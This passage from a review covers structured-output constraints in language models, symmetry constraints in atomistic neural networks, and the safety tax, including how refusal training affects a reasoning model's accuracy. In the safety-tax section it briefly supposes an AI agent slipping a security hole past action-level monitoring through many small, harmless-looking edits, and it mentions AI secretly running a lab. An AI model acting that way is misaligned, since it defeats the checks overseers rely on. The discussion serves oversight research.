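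GPT-5.4-nano is also the clearest case of harm from a mask. A mask that enforced XML lowered the model's accuracy on the maths problems by 59 points, whereas requesting XML without a mask lowered it by only 3. The masked model wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a calculation. A JSON mask did no such damage. On the same XML prompt, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

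In the open-weight models, the formatting request may reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. About 71 per cent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers were least likely to become wrong when the two lengths were similar. When the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer, more than 40 per cent of right answers became wrong. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the mask.

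When answering in a specified format, models missed about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. The net loss was much smaller because they also correctly answered many questions they had missed in free text. Some answers would probably change between any two prompts, so a single answer that is right in free text and wrong in a format is weak evidence that the format caused the error.

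Asking for LaTeX also lowered writing quality scores by 5 to 16 points in the five models tested, with another language model as the judge. Scores were similar after the team removed the LaTeX commands, so the markup alone didn't explain the drop.

### Valid but wrong answers from small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested models of up to 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a user's own device. The main experiment gave three of them 1,000 short problems each, covering arithmetic, last letters, swapped objects, true-or-false logic and calendar requests. One version only asked for JSON in the prompt, while the other used a mask to enforce a schema with a single answer field.

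The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 per cent, but accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

However, many of the right answers that disappeared were in outputs that a program couldn't have used. The share of answers that were both right and in usable form hardly changed, falling from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent. The difference was clearest on arithmetic problems, where the models without the mask got 32.2 per cent right but only 3.3 per cent right in usable form. With the mask, they got 5.3 per cent right. The models may have reached the unusable right answers by writing out their working, which the masked schema left no room for.

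The averages also hide opposite results for different models. The percentages below follow from the losses and averages that Ray reports.

| Model | Right, request only | Right and usable, request only | Right, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 24 | 12 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 13 | 3 | 19 |

SmolLM2's accuracy rose because, without the mask, it rarely produced a right answer in a usable form. Its accuracy with the mask depended on which of two serving programs was used, while the Qwen results were the same with both. The accuracy of a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent, so the loss persists at 3 billion weights.

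In Ray's calendar task, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into JSON objects giving the date, time, duration, attendee and topic of a meeting. All of its outputs were valid with and without the mask, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent when the mask was used. Of the 104 failures under the mask, 102 had only the duration wrong. For one 30-minute request, the object listed a duration of 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

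This appears to contradict the no-harm proof, because if every unmasked output already fits the schema, a mask that allows everything the schema allows should change nothing. The mask may have blocked some valid ways of writing the object, such as a different field order or spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way; the experiment doesn't show which. In either case, the schema allowed the right answers, so the 43.5-point loss comes from enforcement in this set-up and doesn't measure the effect of masking in general.

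### Matched prompts and impossible answers

Nguyen and colleagues accompanied their proof with experiments on eleven models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. They kept the prompt and the grader the same with and without the mask, and they tested two masks. One enforced only the format, while the other also ruled out answers that couldn't be right, such as a string of three letters when the question gave four names.

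Results for the last-letter task appear below. The models used In-Writing, so they reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final JSON.

| Model | No mask | Format mask | Format mask requiring four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

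The format mask made little difference except to Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to write valid JSON without it. Requiring the answer to be one of four letters helped every model in the table, and Llama 3 8B gained 17.4 points.

These gains don't show that the models reasoned better. Many came from repairing slips in copying the answer, such as the missing letter in the earlier example. When a larger model read Llama's free reasoning and wrote the answer in JSON without a mask, the score was 68.7 per cent, so careful copying could have achieved most of the gain. On the maths problems, the stricter mask mainly changed answers such as 28.00 to 28, and a more lenient grader would have accepted 28.00.

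Nguyen and colleagues also used the mask to force models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped slightly or made no difference, but on a 2026 mathematics competition it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's by 6.6. The competition has only 30 problems, so the larger change is about two problems per run.

### Why the studies disagree

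Much of the disagreement comes from grading. Lee and colleagues counted right answers in the wrong format as correct, so their accuracy measure didn't reflect the mask's effect on the share of valid outputs, which rose from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. By that measure, accuracy was 57.3 per cent without the mask and 55.7 per cent with it. If right answers were equally common among valid and invalid outputs, about 32 per cent of outputs would have been both right and valid without the mask, and about 51 per cent with it. On that assumption, masking would greatly improve accuracy for a program that can't read invalid outputs.

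Nguyen and colleagues' strict grader has the opposite effect. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned inside JSON on the last-letter task, the format mask raised its score from 23.1 to 86.7 per cent, probably mostly by putting its answers in a form the grader accepted.

Even a lenient grader can mark correct formatted answers wrong if it can't recognise them. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths problems with a fixed set of rules, which missed right answers written in notation the rules didn't cover. Replacing the rules with a language model reduced the average loss on these problems from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss from formatting was a grading error.

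The studies also gave models different amounts of room to reason. Ray's main schema had no reasoning field, whereas Lee and colleagues provided one and In-Writing leaves the reasoning unmasked. In a smaller follow-up with four models, Ray added a reasoning field to the masked schema. Accuracy rose from 26.8 to 36.5 per cent, higher than the 31.5 per cent for JSON requested without a mask. The follow-up used only 20 examples of each type of problem, but it suggests that the lack of a reasoning field caused much of the loss in the main test.

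Giving the model a reasoning field in the JSON doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In Nguyen and colleagues' last-letter test, SmolLM3-3B scored 0.2 per cent when it had to reason inside the JSON, with or without the mask. When it reasoned before the JSON, it scored 53.6 per cent without the mask and 63.4 per cent with the stricter mask. The format request changed how the model worked on the problem, which a better mask could not have fixed.

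When the prompts match and the model has room to reason, the studies' results largely agree. Lee and colleagues found that the mask lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, close to the 2.2 points in the data-extraction test described at the start. Nguyen and colleagues found that the format mask made little or no difference in most models. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out the small losses, because Lee and colleagues' mask also covered the reasoning and their grader accepted answers that the mask blocked. Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the mask together in their main comparison, so their larger losses can't be attributed to either one alone.

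Model size matters, but less consistently. Under Nguyen and colleagues' stricter mask, Qwen3-1.7B scored 12.4 points lower on the maths problems when it reasoned inside the JSON than when it reasoned beforehand. The gap was 1.4 points for the 4-billion-weight version and 0.5 for the 8-billion-weight version. In Lee and colleagues' tests, however, the request reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy more than SmolLM3-3B's. Training probably matters too. None of these studies tested the largest current models.

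### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If most of the loss arises because the model reasons and formats at the same time, separating the two steps should recover it. Lee and colleagues tested this by letting each open-weight model answer freely, then asking it in a second call to put the answer into the required format. Accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average than when the model gave a formatted answer in a single call. It rose by a statistically significant amount in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in only two.

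In 17 of the 18 model-task combinations, the average score was usually higher than that of free answers and never more than about a point lower. On the science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher than with free answers, so the second call must sometimes have changed the answer as well as its format. Nguyen and colleagues noticed similar corrections in Tam and colleagues' records, where the converting model removed stray hyphens and spaces from last-letter answers. This approach requires an extra call and about twice as many tokens.

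Lee and colleagues' other remedy was turning on the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons in a scratchpad before writing its visible answer. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on average, but it fell significantly in 11 of the 72 comparisons, eight of them on the logic puzzles. Part of the rise came from the extra reasoning, which also helps free answers. When free answers also used thinking, formatted answers scored between 3 points worse and 8 points better, so little of the format tax remained.

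Thinking didn't help with writing in LaTeX, but the second call did. Without thinking, it cut the losses from 5 to 16 points down to 0.5 to 7 points. On the reasoning tasks, adding examples or a schema description to the prompt helped much less than either thinking or the second call.

In-Writing needs only one call. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with free answers, with JSON masked from the first token, and with a second call to a larger model that extracts the answer. These are the results on the school maths problems without worked examples:

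| Model | Free answer | Masked JSON | Second call | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 66.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 72.8 | 46.7 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 85.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 |

Free answers, second-call answers and In-Writing all start from the same reasoning, so they differ only in how reliably the final answer can be read. Qwen3-1.7B's free answers scored low mostly because they did not use the requested wording. A second model found more than twice as many right answers in the same text. Masked JSON involved different reasoning and was usually the least accurate method for the newer models. One exception was Qwen3-8B on the last-letter task, where masked JSON scored 78.4 per cent and In-Writing 74.0.

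In-Writing added 5 to 20 tokens to responses that averaged 100 to 400 tokens. The second call added fewer output tokens because it returned only the answer, but a larger model had to process the entire first response.

The choice of what triggers the mask can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. Qwen3.5-9B's score on the maths problems fell from 93.4 to 61.9 per cent when an opening brace could start the mask too early. Even with the safer end-of-text trigger, a model can miscopy its answer into the answer field. In one example, the model concluded that the answer was $52,500 but wrote 52 in the field.

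Nguyen and colleagues also compared In-Writing with CRANE, which applies the grammar to marked expressions during the reasoning. On maths problems with symbolic answers, In-Writing's largest lead was 32 points, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which scored 77 per cent using In-Writing and 45 per cent using CRANE. CRANE scored a point higher for one of the eight models. The comparison is biased towards In-Writing, because they took CRANE's scores from the original paper but checked In-Writing's formulas by hand and ignored differences in the type of division or rounding.

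In Ray's follow-up, one version reasoned first and then put the answer into JSON. All its outputs were valid, and it scored 40.7 per cent, compared with 36.5 for the masked schema with a reasoning field and 26.8 for the masked schema with only an answer field. On the calendar task, Ray avoided a second call by using ordinary code to check the model's unmasked objects and rewrite them in the required form, which kept accuracy at 91.5 per cent.

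## Built-in and learned symmetries and physical laws as models grow

Most of the experiments so far tested a constraint at one or two network sizes, so they can't show whether it reduces capability more or less as networks get larger. Simulations of atoms provide better evidence. Researchers have compared networks that have some symmetries and physical laws built in with networks that must learn them, on up to 34 million molecules. Atoms obey these rules exactly, so any loss of capability comes from enforcing them.

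These networks replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They take the type and position of each atom and predict the total energy and the force on each atom. A simulation moves every atom slightly according to the force on it, recalculates the forces and repeats, often millions of times.

### Rotations

Suppose two atoms attract each other and the first is to the left of the second, so the force on the first points right. If we rotate the pair 90 degrees anticlockwise, that force should point up, and the energy should stay the same. A network is equivariant if rotating the molecule rotates its predicted forces by the same amount. An ordinary network treats the coordinates as unrelated numbers, so nothing guarantees that its forces will rotate correctly.

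One way to build in equivariance is to have the network calculate only the strength of the force from the distance between the two atoms, then multiply it by an arrow of length 1 pointing from one atom to the other. Rotating the atoms turns the arrow but doesn't change the distance, so the force rotates with them whatever the network's weights are. More elaborate designs also pass arrows and finer directional patterns between layers. The rotation order measures how detailed this directional information is. Order 0 means plain numbers, order 1 means arrows, and higher orders mean finer patterns, which take more computation.

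A network can also learn equivariance through data augmentation, in which engineers train it on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match. They can instead add a soft penalty that grows as the network's results for a molecule and its rotated copy become less consistent.

### Energy conservation

The force on an atom is minus the slope of the energy with respect to the atom's position. If the atoms move and then return to where they started, the energy returns to its original value, so the forces have done no net work. Such forces are called conservative. Engineers build in this property by making the network output only the energy and calculating the forces from its slope, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training. A direct-force network outputs the forces itself, which is faster but doesn't guarantee energy conservation.

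Suppose a spring pulls an atom of mass 1 towards the origin, so the true force at (x, y) is (−x, −y). A direct-force network predicts (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x), an error of 1 per cent. The extra force always pushes the atom anticlockwise. If the atom circles anticlockwise at a distance of 1, its energy is 1, and each lap adds 2π × 0.01, or about 6 per cent.

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure this kind of error with λ, the share of the forces' Jacobian that no energy function could produce. It is 0 for conservative forces and at most 1. In the spring example, λ is 0.01. Four direct-force networks had values between 0.004 and 0.032 on liquid water.

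Data augmentation can't teach energy conservation, because energy conservation constrains derivatives and doesn't correspond to a transformation of the input. A penalty on λ is possible in principle, but computing the full Jacobian for 192 atoms would take up to 576 evaluations of the network. In practice, direct-force networks learn energy conservation only from training forces that obey it.

### Scaling laws

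As researchers spend more computation on training, the loss often falls along a curve called a scaling law:

loss = A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants fitted to the results. Lowering A reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Raising α makes the loss fall faster, so its advantage grows. The table compares three imaginary networks.

| Computation C | A = 1, α = 0.2 | A = 0.5, α = 0.2 | A = 1, α = 0.3 |
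|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The network with the higher α starts with twice the loss of the one with the lower A, but ends with half the other's loss. A built-in rule that changes only A raises or lowers the loss by the same proportion at every network size. If a rule changes α, measurements on small networks could badly underestimate its effect on large ones.

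### Comparisons at equal compute

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four neural network architectures on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. One architecture had no built-in rotational symmetry, and the other three did. EGNN uses vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN uses geometric features of order 2 and above. All four predicted forces directly, so the study tests equivariance but not energy conservation.

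Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, similarly compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, but on a different task, predicting how solid objects move and collide. The table gives α for both studies, fitted separately to the amount of data, the number of parameters (weights) and the computation.

| Task and network | Data | Parameters | Computation |
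|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, no rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Molecules, EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Molecules, GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Molecules, eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Solid objects, ordinary transformer | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Solid objects, equivariant transformer | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On molecules, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. According to the fitted curves, eSEN's loss was 24 per cent lower than the unconstrained network's at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 77 per cent lower at 10¹⁷. The largest unconstrained run took about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The order of the curves' exponents was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

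The four networks also differ in ways other than symmetry, such as their depth and how many neighbouring atoms they consider. In a cleaner test, raising only eSEN's maximum rotation order from 2 to 4 increased α, which supports the view that the directional patterns themselves help. But the comparison provides little evidence about the most flexible designs, because an ordinary transformer failed to learn the task at all.

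On solid objects, the equivariant transformer had about half the ordinary transformer's loss at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents relating loss to computation were too close to tell apart given their uncertainty, so this advantage was roughly constant. With an exponent of 0.27, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss and match the equivariant one.

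The other two columns help explain why the studies disagree. The best split of computation between data and parameters gives a computation exponent of dn/(d + n), where d is the data exponent and n is the parameter exponent. Symmetry raised both exponents on molecules, but on solid objects it raised d and lowered n, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant transformer can represent free movement with very few parameters but needs many more to predict collisions precisely.

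In Brehmer and colleagues' tests, two networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software used the processors less efficiently. That difference could cancel most of a 13-fold advantage.

Better software has since narrowed this gap. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports training equivariant networks 5 to 10 times as fast as before, mainly by compiling the code and using faster routines for the directional calculations. Training on about 113 million structures took between 100 and 750 hours of processor time. The paper does not include an unconstrained network for comparison, but its results show that part of the extra compute that built-in symmetry required was due to immature software.

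They also found that the gains from adding parameters shrank as networks grew. Increasing the network from 0.6 to 3.2 million parameters cut one energy error from 45.9 to 24.5 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, while increasing it from 6.8 to 32.1 million cut the error only from 21.5 to 19.7. An exponent fitted to small networks may therefore not hold for much larger ones. Both scaling studies also used far less computation than the largest language models, which had reached about 10²⁵ operations by 2024.

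### Comparisons at equal numbers of parameters

Qu and Krishnapriyan (2024), in *The Importance of Being Scalable*, argue that built-in constraints limit how much networks improve as they grow. They re-examined EquiformerV2, an equivariant network that had seemed to improve as its rotation order rose from 2 to 6. Because raising the order had also added parameters, they gave the lower-order versions as many parameters as the order-6 version, and many then had a similar error. Adding parameters to the attention mechanism, which weighs information from different atoms, helped most.

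Even an order-0 version did about as well when given a summary of the directions of each atom's neighbours. That summary doesn't change when the molecule rotates, so the version still had some symmetry built in. The experiment therefore tests how elaborate the built-in symmetry needs to be, but not whether a network needs any.

Equivariant networks usually do more computation per parameter, so networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant transformer did about ten times as many operations per parameter as the ordinary one. A lower-order network that performs as well as a higher-order one with the same number of parameters may therefore take less compute to run. Qu and Krishnapriyan made this comparison at only one dataset size and one parameter count, which can't reveal a difference in scaling exponents, so their result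 need not contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result for eSEN, although it seems to.

Qu and Krishnapriyan then designed EScAIP, a network that uses fast attention software and doesn't guarantee equivariant forces. It was at least 10 times as fast as existing networks, used a fifth of the memory and had the lowest errors on several datasets of catalysts, molecules and materials. It also learned to predict nearly equivariant forces. When they rotated a structure, the cosine of the angle between the newly predicted forces and the correctly rotated original ones averaged at least 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees or less.

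Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) describe the debate as ongoing in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, which Krishnapriyan co-wrote and which shares two other authors with *The dark side of the forces*. They consider built-in equivariance most useful on small datasets, and say that robust scaling laws for these networks remain under-explored.

### Comparisons at equal data

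When data are scarce, augmentation can replace built-in symmetry, given enough computation. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data. With little data, the equivariant transformer was far better than the ordinary one, but augmentation closed the gap when training repeated the data thousands of times. With enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

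Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found something similar when they trained on 1 per cent of their molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network overfitted and its loss stopped following the scaling law. With augmentation, α returned to 0.14, the value for fresh data. Augmentation therefore substituted for more molecules, but the gap between this network and eSEN kept growing with computation.

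Adding five rotated copies of every molecule to the loss made each training step take about six times as much computation and did not change the computation exponent.

A further test imposed the symmetry after training by rotating each molecule in many ways, running the unconstrained network on every copy, rotating the predicted forces back and averaging them. With enough rotations, this makes any network almost exactly equivariant. It is also a form of projection, because the average over all rotations is the nearest equivariant function if every orientation is equally likely. The error barely fell, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 rotations, so little of the error came from failing to rotate forces correctly. The equivariant networks' advantage must therefore come mainly from learning the forces themselves better, whether because of the symmetry or other differences in design.

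*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) proposes TransIP, a method that applies a penalty inside the network. An ordinary transformer turns the molecule into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small second network uses this embedding and a rotation to predict the embedding of the rotated molecule. The penalty is the squared difference between this prediction and the transformer's actual embedding of the rotated molecule. Training therefore encourages embeddings that change predictably under rotation, without specifying how they should change.

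They compared TransIP with the same transformer trained on augmented data, using about 4 million molecules. The table gives the average force error after short training runs, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (meV/Å).

| Parameters | Augmentation | TransIP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 |

TransIP performed better than the augmented network at every size, but the larger gaps probably exaggerate its advantage. The augmented network got worse as it grew, which suggests that its larger versions had not trained properly. Longer training or different settings might have helped them.

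After 80 passes through the data, the largest TransIP network, which learns equivariance, had a force error of 14.7 meV/Å, compared with 11.1 for a small eSEN network, 9.0 for GemNet-OC and 6.8 for a medium eSEN network. TransIP had a lower energy error than small eSEN and was faster, processing about 25,000 atoms per second compared with 15,000. Its accuracy therefore came close to that of small eSEN, the smallest network with built-in equivariance, but the best force error with built-in symmetry was less than half of TransIP's.

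TransIP also used some built-in rules. It calculates forces from the slope of the energy, so energy conservation is a hard constraint. In the 80-pass runs, it also received the distances between atoms, which don't change under rotation.

Results on images are mixed too. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data and the training method can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. But networks of every kind were less equivariant on new images than on their training images. Even networks designed to be equivariant broke the symmetry slightly, because their layers process images as grids of pixels.

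### What direct forces gain and lose

Bigi and colleagues trained conservative and direct-force versions of the same network, PET, on liquid water.

| | Conservative | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Force error, meV/Å | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| Training time per pass | 15.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Time per simulation step | 19.4 ms | 8.6 ms |

Predicting forces directly made training almost three times as fast and simulation more than twice as fast, but raised the error by 28 per cent. Some of the extra error comes from the direct version's shorter range rather than from its lack of energy conservation. In the conservative version, the force on an atom depends on the energies assigned to its neighbours, and those energies depend on the neighbours' own neighbours. This roughly doubles the distance over which atoms can affect one another. When versions trained only on forces were given a third layer for exchanging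 information between atoms, the direct version's error fell from 32.8 to 24.3 and the conservative version's from 20.8 to 18.6.

The comparison also holds the dataset fixed. On large datasets, training time can limit accuracy, and a direct-force network can make more passes through the data with the same amount of computation. Bigi and colleagues note that direct-force networks have matched the accuracy of conservative ones under these conditions.

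The test errors do not predict what happens in a simulation, where small violations build up over many steps, as in weather forecasting. Bigi and colleagues simulated isolated water, whose total energy should stay constant. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with the conservative network, but rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with the direct version, even though λ was only 0.004. At that rate, the water would heat up by 7,000 degrees in a nanosecond. With ORB, a general-purpose direct-force network, the water heated up about ten times as fast.

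Simulations often use a thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature near a target, here 300 kelvin. A gentle thermostat left the direct version of PET 13 degrees too hot and ORB 51 degrees too hot. A strong one that acted on each atom separately brought both to within half a degree of the target. But it also slowed the movement of molecules through the water about fivefold. Simulations had to run longer to explore as many arrangements, which cancelled out the speed gained from direct forces.

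Another thermostat adjusted all the speeds together and barely disturbed the motion. With it, ORB's average temperature was only 1 degree too high, but its hydrogen atoms averaged 336 kelvin and its oxygen atoms 230 kelvin. Rescaling the speeds to keep the total energy constant caused the same kind of imbalance in another direct-force network. A correction can therefore enforce a rule for the whole system while its parts still behave wrongly.

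Direct forces also made it harder to find stable arrangements of atoms. The usual method follows the forces until they vanish, but non-conservative forces can push atoms around in circles indefinitely. In tests on samples of liquid water, with a strict criterion for success, ORB's searches succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 83 and 88 per cent for two general-purpose conservative networks. Other differences between these networks may partly explain the gap. The two versions of PET were much closer, at 52 per cent with direct forces and 58 per cent with conservative ones.

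### Adding the rule later

A network can be trained without energy conservation first and then fine-tuned to conserve energy. Bigi and colleagues trained a network to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned its energy output so that the slopes of the energy gave accurate forces. The fine-tuned network had a force error of 20.0 meV/Å, close to the 19.4 meV/Å of a network trained to conserve energy from the start, and a slightly lower energy error. Fine-tuning took one day on one GPU, whereas training the fully conservative network took two days on four. The one-day figure excludes the direct-force training, but each pass of that training was almost three times as fast as a conservative one.

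This agrees with the results for projection layers, where adding a hard constraint to a finished network worked much better when the network was then trained further. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh recommend the same order for large networks, with direct forces first and conservative forces second.

The two kinds of force can also share the work during a simulation. Bigi and colleagues trained a network to produce both, used the direct forces at every step and corrected them with the conservative forces at every eighth. If a conservative step takes F times as long as a direct one, and the correction comes every M steps, the average time per step is

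1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of a direct-force simulation. With F = 2 and M = 8, this is 1.125. In practice, the simulation was about 20 per cent slower than with direct forces alone. Its temperatures were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, including the separate temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen.

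## Safety taxes and the cost of learned safety behaviour

Unlike the physical laws that atoms obey, the rules for what a language model shouldn't help people do have no exact equations, so developers teach most safety rules through training. AI safety researchers call the capability or efficiency lost through this training an alignment tax or a safety tax.

### Where the terms come from

The idea predates both names. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut to build a superintelligence. The other hurries, but takes enough care to have at least a 25 per cent chance of building an aligned advanced AI, one that pursues the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever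 was less. The argument rested mainly on analogies, such as NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano used it for the competence people give up by insisting on an AI that reliably tries to do what they want. According to the EA Forum's entry on *alignment tax*, he distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax, such as agreements between developers, and ways to reduce it. The same entry gives "safety tax" as a synonym. The origin of that term is less clear, but the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt was using it by October 2024, five months before *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models.

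Most early measurements concerned training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues reported that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried. These results predate reasoning models, in which researchers have since measured much larger losses.

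### A tax that varies with capability

A single percentage cannot describe the safety tax if more capable systems need different precautions, so *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the tax as a function of capability. For each level of capability, the function gives the investment in safety needed to avert the danger, divided by the investment in capability. If developers spent $100 million making a system capable and had to spend $10 million making it safe, the tax would be 10 per cent.

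Some dangers have a lasting solution. Once builders know how to make fire-resistant walls, they can use them in much taller buildings. Other dangers, such as attacks on computers, need continuing work because new systems bring new weaknesses. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to involve both kinds. For these technologies, the safety tax starts low, peaks while safety research is unfinished and settles at a long-run level. The height of the peak matters most, because developers could easily agree to pay 0.1 per cent of the capability's cost, but paying 1,000 times that cost would take very serious coordination.

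Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) places the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or secretly run a leading AI laboratory, so they have few ways to threaten humanity's survival. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of how to control it. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure.

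Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and there is no data yet to test it. If it is right, the capability losses measured on today's models could be far below the peak. Those measurements also leave out the cost of safety research, which Cotton-Barratt counts as part of the safety tax.

### Confining the tax to dangerous actions

A company that pays a large tax on everything its AI does may lose customers to one that pays none. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that fewer than 1 per cent of tasks carry catastrophic risk, so developers could reserve expensive precautions for those. If a share f of actions costs k times as much as before, the average cost is multiplied by

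1 + f(k − 1)

If 1 per cent of actions cost ten times as much as the rest, the average cost per action rises by 9 per cent (1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.09). In Gooen's own example, 0.1 per cent of actions cost 100 times as much, which raises the average by 9.9 per cent.

The calculation assumes that software can recognise the dangerous actions perfectly without using any resources, and that these actions take the same resources as other actions before precautions are added. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

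| Case | Increase in average cost |
|---|---|
| Precautions on exactly the dangerous 1% | 9% |
| Checking every action adds 2% to its cost | 11% |
| Software also flags 5% of harmless actions | 54% |
| Dangerous actions originally cost ten times as much as others | 83% |

False alarms matter so much because harmless actions are 99 times as common as dangerous ones. Missing dangerous actions makes the system look less costly. If the software misses a tenth of them, the average cost rises by only 8.1 per cent, but those actions go ahead with no extra protection. The last row may be realistic too, since Gooen counts developing frontier AI models as a critical task, and that work uses a lot of computing power.

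Gooen thinks some dangerous tasks are easy to recognise, and expects that customers would choose a much more expensive, more reliable agent for their most important work. Organisations can also design their processes so that few actions are dangerous. For example, a company gives a few trusted people access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests.

The main objection is that risk may be spread too widely to isolate. An AI agent could add a security hole to a program through twenty small edits, each of which looks harmless. Gooen accepts that this is possible but doesn't expect it if developers make a decent effort, though Gooen offers no measurements of how concentrated the risk is. Restricting access is a better answer to this example, because a vetted agent could inspect the whole program before release even if nobody had flagged the separate edits.

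### Reasoning after safety training

Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax on s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that reasons at length before answering. In each run, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Every example in DirectRefusal has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning written by another model. The table gives average accuracy on maths and science questions and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

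| Stage of training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. Refusing harmful questions can't by itself explain the loss, because a model could refuse all of them and still solve maths problems as before. Five passes through examples with almost no reasoning may have taught the model to reason less about everything.

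Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own output. They had a 7-billion-parameter version of the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. Before safety training, its accuracy was 57.8 per cent and it responded safely to 38.3 per cent of harmful requests.

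| Safety dataset | Accuracy, original text | Safe responses | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% | 42.3% | 98.4% |

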